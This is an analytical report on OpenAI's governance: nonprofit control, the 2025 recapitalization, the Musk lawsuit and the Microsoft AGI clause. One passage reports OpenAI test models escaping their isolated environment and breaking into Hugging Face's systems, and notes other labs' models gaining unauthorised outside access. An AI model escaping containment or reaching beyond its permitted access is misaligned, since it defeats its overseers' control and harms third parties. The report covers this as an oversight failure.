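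Defenders reply that critics overlook the democratic benefits, which Wilkins and Tucker (2026) call "civic dividends" in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*. A public stake can at least give voters some say over companies that would otherwise answer only to private investors. How the government uses that say will depend on who wins elections. *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reported that by October progressives were already discussing how they might use the government's stakes for their own goals, looking ahead to 2028.

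## Can a charity keep control? OpenAI from 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began as a charity, but donors would not pay for the computing power it wanted, so it had to decide what to offer investors. The charity still exists and appoints the directors of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But it has given up most of its direct control over the company and its claim to the largest profits.

### What the founders promised

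OpenAI announced itself in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company that would try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Sam Altman and Elon Musk were its co-chairs, and Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever led the technical work. OpenAI promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish. But its certificate of incorporation, the document that created it under Delaware law, committed it to seek to open source its technology for the public benefit only "when applicable".

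The announcement also mentioned $1 billion in funding commitments. Musk had pressed for that figure in an email the month before because he thought a smaller one would look hopeless beside the budgets of Google and Facebook. He offered to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in total donations. Musk gave $38 million of that, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

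In private, the founders expected the openness to end. Sutskever wrote to Musk in January 2016 that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that OpenAI did not have to share the science, although sharing it helped recruitment in the short term. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI did publish a lot in its early years, so its public promise of openness had some substance, but donors and new employees had less reason than the founders to expect the openness to be temporary.

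### The argument over control in 2017

By mid-2017 the founders agreed that OpenAI needed much more money, and discussed setting up a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. In September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that this structure could give Musk sole control over an AGI, even though one of OpenAI's aims was to prevent an AGI dictatorship. They also told Altman that they had not been able to fully trust his judgement during the negotiations and did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

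Musk answered that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. He wrote that they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk then tried and failed to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018.

OpenAI stayed purely charitable in 2017 largely because its founders could not agree on who should control a for-profit version. They already doubted that a charity could raise enough money, so the structure was likely to change once they agreed on terms.

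### The Charter and the capped-profit company

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter that defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In it, OpenAI said its main duty was to humanity and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and other stakeholders.

The Charter's most unusual pledge was that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. No ordinary company would promise this to its investors, but it makes sense for a charity whose purpose is a good outcome, regardless of who produces it.

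Eleven months later OpenAI created its capped-profit company, which the nonprofit's board controlled. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the directors could have a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where their interests conflicted with the mission. In the company's operating agreement, OpenAI warned investors that the mission came before profit and advised them to think of their money as something like a donation.

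This structure was a serious attempt to raise private money without giving up charitable control. Investors would take most of a modest profit from AGI, but most of an enormous profit would go to the charity. The board could also refuse to sell an AGI at all.

### The board dismisses Altman

The nonprofit's control had its hardest test on 17 November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They had the legal power to dismiss him.

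Altman was back five days later. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees had threatened to leave, Microsoft had offered to hire them, and some investors were considering a lawsuit against the board. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo remained on the new board. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products.

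The directors had legal authority over an organisation that could not function without its staff or Microsoft's computing power. The staff could leave and Microsoft could use its computing power elsewhere, so in practice the board could not dismiss the chief executive over their objections. A charity that owned its data centres, or had employees loyal mainly to its mission, would be in a stronger position.

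The episode is weaker evidence about whether a charity could stop a dangerous model, because the directors never claimed to be doing that. They also explained themselves poorly, and a better-prepared board might have kept more support.

### The plan to separate the charity from the company

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run the business by itself. The nonprofit would hold shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. Investors had a strong interest in the change. SoftBank, for example, disclosed in 2025 that it would cut a planned $30 billion investment by $10 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

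Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had already opened a review in October 2024. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

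In May 2025, under pressure from both of them and from the critics who had written to them in April, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control. It still wanted to create the PBC and remove the profit caps. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) said that it was fully complying with its legal obligations, and that many of its opponents' legal arguments failed given "a fair account of the facts".

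The two states announced on 28 October 2025 that they would not object. The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change, including a former OpenAI employee.

| | Capped-profit company, 2019 to 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission or profit | Mission came first | Directors would at best balance the two | Mission alone counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
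| Nonprofit's control | Managed the company | No more than a minority shareholder has | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can veto safety decisions |
| Authority over AGI once built | Reserved for the nonprofit | None | None beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | A stake reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
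| Pledge to stop and assist | Yes | No by default | Yes, through the Charter |

Not For Private Gain considered the outcome much better than the proposal, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The attorneys general had limited options because OpenAI had already raised money from investors who expected a change. They chose to negotiate conditions rather than take OpenAI to court and risk losing.

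### The conditions

The signed agreement with California, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's parallel statement impose about 20 conditions. The most important ones for control are:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission. They may not take shareholders' financial interests into account.
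- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings. Within a year, at least one more person must also sit only on the Foundation's board.
- The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about how much that is, the Foundation's board decides.
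- The company must report publicly on its mission every year.

California also gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a reduction in the Foundation's special rights. The state could use that time to prepare a lawsuit, but the notice does not give it a veto. The Foundation's board may even give up control entirely, although its directors would have to justify that as serving the mission.

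The Charter's pledge to stop and assist also has less legal force than the table might suggest. Both states made the company adopt the Charter as its principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the pledge would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation.

In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the California Attorney General expressed confidence that the concessions would protect the charitable assets and make safety a priority. Some experts were less sure. They told CalMatters, in an article carried by LAist, that the deal could revive worries that OpenAI was misusing the tax exemptions it had received as a charity.

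### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation's ordinary shares, about 26% of the total, give it a claim on the company's value, while its Class N stock lets it appoint directors. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains that the Foundation could therefore sell all its ordinary shares and still choose the board.

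Selling its shares would, however, make the Foundation's power to choose directors less secure. Other shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. They own 74% of the shares, so if the Foundation opposed a removal, about 90% of their shares would have to support it (66.7 ÷ 74). If the Foundation sold everything, two-thirds would be enough. It would still appoint each replacement, but investors could keep removing directors who displeased them.

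The Foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of the company and any new class of shares with a vote on directors. These powers protect the mission from shareholders, but they may also protect managers. The Financial Times reported in February 2025, in an article cited by Not For Private Gain, that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a takeover by Musk. A board loyal to Altman could use the same rights to keep dissatisfied investors from replacing him.

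Much therefore depends on who the Foundation's directors are, and nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. When the restructuring took effect, the only one who did not was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. The other directors appoint themselves to the company's board and are responsible for judging their own performance there.

The two roles should not conflict on safety, because the directors must put the mission first in both, but they can conflict on almost everything else. If the Foundation wanted the company to stop lobbying against an AI law, a director on both boards would have to consider only the charity's purpose in one meeting and balance it against profit in the other. The states require annual training for these directors, but the company's compliance officer helps provide it.

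People outside OpenAI cannot tell exactly which decisions count as safety matters and which as ordinary business, because the agreements do not fully define "safety" and the September 2024 resolution setting out the committee's authority is not public. A narrow reading would limit the Foundation's veto to tests and model releases, while a broad one could extend it to military contracts or how fast the company trains new models.

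### What the nonprofit would have received under the caps

The Foundation traded its right to all profits above the caps for a much larger ordinary stake. Whether this was a good trade depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes and how high the caps were. OpenAI has not fully disclosed the caps.

A simple model shows why the caps matter. Let V be everything the company ever pays to its owners, in today's money, and let K be the most that the owners other than the nonprofit could together receive under the caps. Assume that the nonprofit received 2% of all payments until the other owners reached K, and everything after that. Its total would be 0.02V if 0.98V is at most K, and V − K otherwise. Under the new structure it receives 0.26V, ignoring its right to extra shares and any later dilution.

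The table uses two invented values of K. If investors had put in $50 billion, K would be $500 billion with an average cap of 10 times their money, and $2 trillion with an average cap of 40 times.

| Total paid to owners (V) | Nonprofit, caps totalling $500 billion | Nonprofit, caps totalling $2 trillion | Nonprofit with 26% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
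| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,500 billion | $40 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,500 billion | $3,000 billion | $1,300 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9,500 billion | $8,000 billion | $2,600 billion |

The old capped structure gives the nonprofit more than the new one once V exceeds K ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times K. This threshold is roughly $680 billion with the lower caps and $2.7 trillion with the higher ones. The nonprofit therefore gets more under the new structure if OpenAI is a moderate success, but less if it transforms the economy, which is the case the founders designed the caps for.

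OpenAI's value in October 2025, about $500 billion, was an average over many possible futures. Suppose there was a 90% chance that it would pay its owners $200 billion and a 10% chance that it would pay them $3.2 trillion, which averages $500 billion. The nonprofit's share under the old arrangement would then have been worth about $274 billion with the lower caps and $124 billion with the higher ones, compared with $130 billion for a 26% stake. The exchange would have been roughly fair with the higher caps, but with the lower ones it would have cost the nonprofit more than half of what it had.

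The Foundation also received a warrant, which is a right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI described these shares as significant additional equity but did not say how many there would be. Tenfold growth would make the company worth about $5 trillion, if it issued no other shares. At that value, the nonprofit would have received 60% under the higher caps. To match this, the warrant would need to provide free new shares equal to about 85% of all existing shares, which seems unlikely.

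Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public. The target requires the share price to grow by about 17% a year, and the Foundation gets nothing from the warrant if the price reaches the target a year late. The ordinary stake, however, has the advantage that the Foundation can sell shares and spend the money now, whereas under the caps it would have received little until the company had made enormous profits.

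### Musk v. Altman

In August 2024 Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI to reverse the change, alleging breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He argued that they had accepted his donations for a nonprofit and used them to build a commercial business that made them rich. He also accused Microsoft of assisting the breach by investing $10 billion in 2023.

Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and order $150 billion in damages, payable to a charitable trust, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). To win, he had to show that his early communications with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust and that the two men had then violated it.

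The case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. Some of Musk's best evidence came from Brockman, who had written in a journal in OpenAI's early days that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Musk's lawyers also presented hours of testimony about the board firing Altman, to suggest that Altman was dishonest and not committed to the mission. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, conceded that the nonprofit still owned about a quarter of the company, but compared the result to a museum's gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos.

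OpenAI's best evidence concerned Musk's conduct. Altman and Brockman testified that he had demanded control, stopped giving money when they refused, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had founded a competitor, xAI. The 2017 emails support part of this account. Musk had negotiated over the terms of a for-profit company, which makes it hard to believe that he objected to having one at all. The emails do not settle whether OpenAI broke its promises, because a charity has a duty to its purpose and the public, and a donor's bad motives would not cancel that duty.

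The jurors never got that far. They had to decide first whether Musk had sued in time, and the limit for a breach of charitable trust was three years. OpenAI argued that he was too late because his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the profit caps. (Not For Private Gain's comparison treats the caps as lasting until 2025.)

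On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive", and it did rest on a finding about what Musk knew and when. But neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

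Molo said he planned to appeal. The judge suggested this would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The ruling does not resolve the question for the attorneys general, and California's agreement expressly reserves the state's rights in other litigation.

### The first year under the new structure

The trial also produced the best evidence so far that the Foundation uses its powers. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, had caused other delays by asking for more information, and had met no pushback. His testimony deserves some weight because he was under oath, but the public does not know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted or how much they cost. A board can impose a short delay much more easily than it can cancel a profitable product.

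That September, Not For Private Gain (2026) compared OpenAI's conduct with 20 of its commitments. The group judged OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more, mostly because there was no sign of a violation. It had to presume this often because OpenAI has disclosed so little. It considered OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: putting the mission first on safety issues, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors on the company's board. The remaining four were uncertain, partly met or not yet due.

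The most visible problem is resources. The Foundation had no chief executive, and there was no public evidence that it employed anyone to oversee the company. The part-time directors on the Safety and Security Committee were responsible for supervising thousands of people. At the trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". His description is hard to reconcile with the agreements, which made the Foundation responsible for checking the company's safety decisions.

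OpenAI's most serious safety failure of the year followed in July. It disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later. The company took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack.

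Not For Private Gain treats the incident as a reason to doubt that the company puts the mission first, but the evidence for that is suggestive at most. Anthropic and Meta models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, so the failure was not peculiar to OpenAI's form of ownership, and engineers at a pure charity could make the same mistakes. OpenAI has not made clear whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings or whether commercial pressure influenced the decision to resume, which are the questions that matter for charitable control. It did give the committee oversight of the investigation, and it slowed some model training while it added safeguards.

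On 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano as the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led a safety team at OpenAI, so he can challenge technical claims that other directors might have to accept. But he and Kolter are only two of the Foundation's 11 directors. The other nine, including two financial executives who joined in July, sit on both boards.

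The OpenAI Report Card, a critics' website that graded the first year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It suggested that Christiano's appointment was partly a response to bad publicity, and pointed to directors with personal stakes in OpenAI's business partners. It also criticised OpenAI for dissolving four safety teams over about two years.

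The website also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission statement, while Not For Private Gain found no public change to the mission since the restructuring. They probably refer to different texts. OpenAI can shorten its summary of the mission, but the agreements protect the legal purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation. That purpose, as the Delaware Department of Justice describes it, still includes the safe development and distribution of AGI.

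By September, California was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents.

### The country's richest charity

The Foundation had about $14 million at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it had about $167 billion, more than Harvard University or the Gates Foundation, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained in December 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's breakdown: $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more.

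In 2025 the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Grants have since grown quickly. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, says the Foundation had approved $1 billion in the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of its assets. A private foundation with the same assets would generally have to pay out 5% a year, or more than $8 billion, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains that the OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation and has no such minimum.

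The Foundation has said it will spend $25 billion on curing diseases and making society resilient to AI. It has reasons to spend slowly, since a new charity can easily waste money and the Foundation hired its first full-time staff only in March 2026. But OpenAI's leaders expect AGI soon, and if they are right, much of the useful work on resilience has to happen in the next few years.

The wealth also makes it harder for the Foundation to regulate the company impartially. If the Foundation halted an important model and OpenAI's shares fell by 10%, it would lose about $14 billion on paper, many times what it gives away in a year. Charity law stops the Foundation's directors from keeping the money, but they could sincerely believe that a higher share price would help more people. Selling most of the shares and investing elsewhere would reduce this conflict. The Foundation could do so and still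 choose the company's directors through its Class N stock, though it would lose some protection against their removal, as well as any future gains on the shares it sold.

### Going public

*42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for a public stock offering in June 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. The attorneys general were investigating OpenAI's treatment of users, including children, not the restructuring. By September, the offering was reportedly expected in 2027 or sooner.

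A public offering would bring in shareholders who never agreed to treat their money as a donation. Bracy, a member of a coalition that pressed California to intervene, wants the Securities and Exchange Commission to make OpenAI explain the risks of buying shares in a company controlled by a charity. Clear disclosure would help the Foundation too, because investors who knew in advance that it might halt a model would have less reason to complain if it did.

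If the company issued new shares in the offering, the Foundation's percentage stake would also fall, but its Class N rights would not shrink in the same way. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to create another class of shares with voting rights over directors, or to weaken the Class N stock. New investors may still press for such changes, and the Foundation's board would decide whether to approve them. Nine of that board's 11 members are also directors of the company selling the shares.

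## The exclusive licence between OpenAI and Microsoft

The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors, but since 2019 a contract with Microsoft has largely determined who else may use OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's licence was exclusive for most of that time. It also included an unusual term, the AGI clause, which would change Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies rewrote the clause repeatedly and apparently removed it in April 2026.

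### Why Microsoft wanted exclusivity

An investor who pays for a technology but gets no rights to it may end up financing a competitor. Microsoft had once benefited from such a mistake by IBM, which it supplied in the early days of the personal computer. In April 2022, as Microsoft prepared to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. At the Musk trial, according to GeekWire, he explained that Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for OpenAI and itself, so its own AI teams went short of computing power and it was "outsourcing" much of its core development.

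A non-exclusive licence would have protected Microsoft against losing access, but an exclusive one was worth more. If several cloud companies could sell the same model, they would compete on price and each would earn little from it. A company that expects less competition can afford to pay the developer more in advance.

Under the exclusive licence, OpenAI kept the right to sell its own technology, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot could therefore compete while using the same models.

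### Why OpenAI held back AGI

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) said it would pay for computing power by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI said that building a product was the obvious way to raise the money, but would change its focus. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI could refuse to license any particular technology if that would conflict with its mission.

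A charity can sell by-products to fund its main work, but AGI was OpenAI's main work. Exclusive rights to a system that could do most jobs would also give one company enormous power. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* describes the cut-off as intended to prevent this.

The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the provision in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

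### The clause from 2019 to 2026

OpenAI and Microsoft's 36-page contract from 2019 became public as an exhibit in the Musk trial. It defines AGI almost exactly as OpenAI's Charter does, as a system that outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This works as a description of a goal but is difficult to apply as a contract term. It is unclear, for example, whether "most" refers to tasks or wages, and whether a system that cannot do physical work could qualify.

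OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) noted. Accounts differ on what Microsoft would then lose. Willison (2026) writes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that all of Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would become void. *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* reports that Microsoft would lose only technology that OpenAI developed afterwards.

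Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 came with a new test for AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion. The Information revealed the test in December 2024, and Willison quotes it.

A profit figure is easier to measure than general intelligence, but it has little to do with danger or public benefit. A system that could design weapons but earned nothing would not count as AGI, while a very profitable office assistant might. Whether OpenAI had met the test would also be open to dispute, because it needed only systems able to generate the profit, and judging that ability requires a forecast.

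The threshold may also have been rising. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, describes a memo to Microsoft's board that put the company's own target return at $92 billion, increasing by 20% a year from 2025. If the AGI test rose with the returns owed to investors, OpenAI would have needed more profit each year to meet it.

**October 2025.** OpenAI and Microsoft changed the clause as part of OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation. OpenAI (2025) announced these terms:

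- An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights would be exclusive until AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods through 2030, or until the panel verified AGI if that came first.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

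The end date for research did not apply to model architecture, weights or the code for running and fine-tuning models, because the companies did not count these as research. Microsoft kept its rights to all of them. Musk's lawyer suggested at the trial that Microsoft's access had included AGI since 2023, but OpenAI's announcement presents the rights to later models as new, and Piedmont Exedra also dates them to 2025.

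The companies did not name the panel's members or publish its criteria, as The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out. They also did not publish the definition the panel would apply.

In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest in OpenAI and distribute some of its products. OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the exclusive licence, the revenue share and the contractual definition of AGI had not changed. The public still did not know the definition.

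In April 2026 the companies changed the contract after all. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell AI products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would break their agreement. Microsoft announced that its licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. That total is reportedly $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026).

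Willison and other commentators concluded that the AGI clause was dead. They are clearly right about the payments and the licence to models. The announcement did not mention research methods, so verified AGI might still end Microsoft's access to those before 2030.

### If OpenAI declared AGI in 2028

OpenAI aims to have a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Suppose it succeeds, declares AGI, and has sales of, say, $100 billion a year from then on. SmarterX puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%, so OpenAI would owe Microsoft $20 billion a year while the share lasted.

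| Version in force | What Microsoft could use | What OpenAI would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | At most, technology from before AGI | Microsoft's capped return on its investment |
| 2023, as reported | The same, if OpenAI's systems could earn the required profit; otherwise everything through 2030 | A capped return of $92 billion, or about $191 billion after four increases of 20% |
| October 2025 and February 2026, if the panel agreed | Models and products through 2032, including the AGI, but no longer exclusively; no further access to research methods | No revenue share on new sales |
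| October 2025 and February 2026, if the panel disagreed | Models and products through 2032, exclusively; research methods through 2030 | $20 billion a year until the panel verified AGI |
| April 2026 | Models and products through 2032, including the AGI, but not exclusively | $20 billion a year through 2030, until total payments reached $38 billion |

Since October 2025 Microsoft has also owned about 27% of OpenAI, with no cap on its returns. It would keep those shares in either case, and OpenAI would still have to pay for any computing power it used. In July 2019 Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, predicted that the real money would come from cloud sales, according to internal emails reported by GeekWire.

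The largest change came in October 2025, when Microsoft gained the right to use the AGI whether or not the panel agreed with the declaration. Under the earlier versions, a declaration that held up would have denied Microsoft access to the AGI. Under the new terms, it mainly affected exclusivity, research methods and money.

In the example, a favourable decision by the panel would have saved OpenAI $60 billion over three years, but under the April terms it would save nothing. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI reaches the $38 billion limit after $190 billion of sales, which could happen before 2028.

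### One side gains by declaring, the other by denying

When a valuable right ends at a vague milestone, the party obliged to honour it has a reason to say the milestone has been reached, and the party that holds it has a reason to disagree. Neither needs to be dishonest, because reasonable people can read an unclear definition differently, and each side will tend to prefer the reading that benefits it.

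By 2025, OpenAI executives, including Altman, believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella was sceptical and Microsoft wanted the clause removed, according to press reports that OODA Loop summarised. Windows Central mentioned claims that OpenAI considered basing a declaration on a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Microsoft could have sued for bad faith, but an AI company can lose its lead before a slow lawsuit ends, and Windows Central noted that this one might have been slow.

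The disagreement also helps explain why the clause was easy to agree on in 2019 and hard to remove later. Suppose a successful declaration would cost Microsoft $50 billion and gain OpenAI the same amount. If Microsoft put the chance at 1% in 2019, the clause's expected cost to it was only $0.5 billion. If OpenAI put the chance at 20%, the clause was worth $10 billion to it, so both could be happy with the bargain.

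Now suppose that by 2025 Microsoft put the chance at 10% and OpenAI at 30%. Microsoft would pay up to $5 billion to remove the clause, but OpenAI would want at least $15 billion. A cash deal would fail, so Microsoft would need to offer something worth more to OpenAI than it cost Microsoft.

Microsoft's investment gave it approval rights over major decisions at OpenAI. A Microsoft executive testified that these rights covered OpenAI's conversion to a public benefit corporation, GeekWire reported. OpenAI needed the conversion to secure $10 billion of SoftBank's planned investment. In October 2025 Microsoft supported the conversion and received rights to models built after AGI.

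OpenAI also gained some freedom in the exchange. It could now release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply computing power. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners. An exclusive licence can restrict more than the choice of customers. If the permission to release open weights was new, as the announcement implies, the earlier contract had also limited OpenAI's ability to give its own work away.

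The panel made a self-serving declaration of AGI less likely to succeed, but it could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so OpenAI could still choose when to make one, or never do so. Both chief executives also disparaged the concept the panel was supposed to judge. In August 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder noted, and Nadella had dismissed self-declared milestones earlier that year.

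### Protection for the public, or bargaining power?

The original clause looks like a sincere attempt to protect the public. It used the Charter's definition and left the decision to the board of a charity. Microsoft's executives thought AGI was remote, so OpenAI probably did not expect much commercial advantage from the clause. Concern about Microsoft's influence was also reasonable. When Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, Musk complained that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

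But the clause gave the public no rights. It would have let OpenAI withhold an AGI from Microsoft without requiring OpenAI to share it with anyone else. OpenAI could have kept the system for its own products or sold access to another company. Any protection for the public depended on OpenAI's board, which could also agree to give up the clause.

The later versions fit the bargaining explanation much better. A clause meant to prevent one company from controlling a powerful system should depend on what the system can do, not on whether it can pay investors about $100 billion. In October 2025, OpenAI also gave Microsoft access to post-AGI models while seeking its consent to a corporate restructuring. I think the clause began mainly as protection and became mainly a means of bargaining, because OpenAI needed money and computing power from Microsoft, the company the clause restrained.

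The trade may have served the mission, since OpenAI needed capital to build AGI at all, but the same argument would justify giving up almost any safeguard that investors disliked. A public-purpose limit on a licence would be stronger if someone other than the developer had to consent to its removal, and if the limit depended on specified capabilities that outside evaluators could test.

### What the April agreement left in place

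The end of exclusivity limited Microsoft's power more than the unused AGI clause had. OpenAI can now license its models to other companies and sell all its products through any cloud. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). However, Microsoft already has a licence to use any AGI that OpenAI builds before 2033, while other companies and the public would get access only on the terms OpenAI chooses.

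The two companies still depend on each other. OpenAI's commitments made up 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders at the time of one earnings report that Foley cites. Microsoft earned about $10 billion from its agreements with OpenAI in a single quarter, nearly 11% of its revenue, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). Microsoft has meanwhile begun to build its own frontier models, according to Sweezy's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (2026).

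With the AGI clause gone, the Foundation's safety powers are the main public-interest limit on what OpenAI hands over to Microsoft. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, but neither company said in its announcement whether a halt would also keep the weights from Microsoft. The "safety guardrails" promised in October 2025 for post-AGI models might settle this, but the companies did not define them, and Microsoft did not mention them in its April announcement.

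## Can a company with shareholders be held to a public purpose?

OpenAI has a charity above it to protect its purpose. Anthropic has no such charity, and its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) protects its purpose only weakly, because Delaware law does little to force a reluctant board to act on it. Anthropic has therefore added a trust and several special classes of shares. Nobody knows yet whether these additions would keep the company to its purpose if that became very expensive.

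### What Delaware law can enforce

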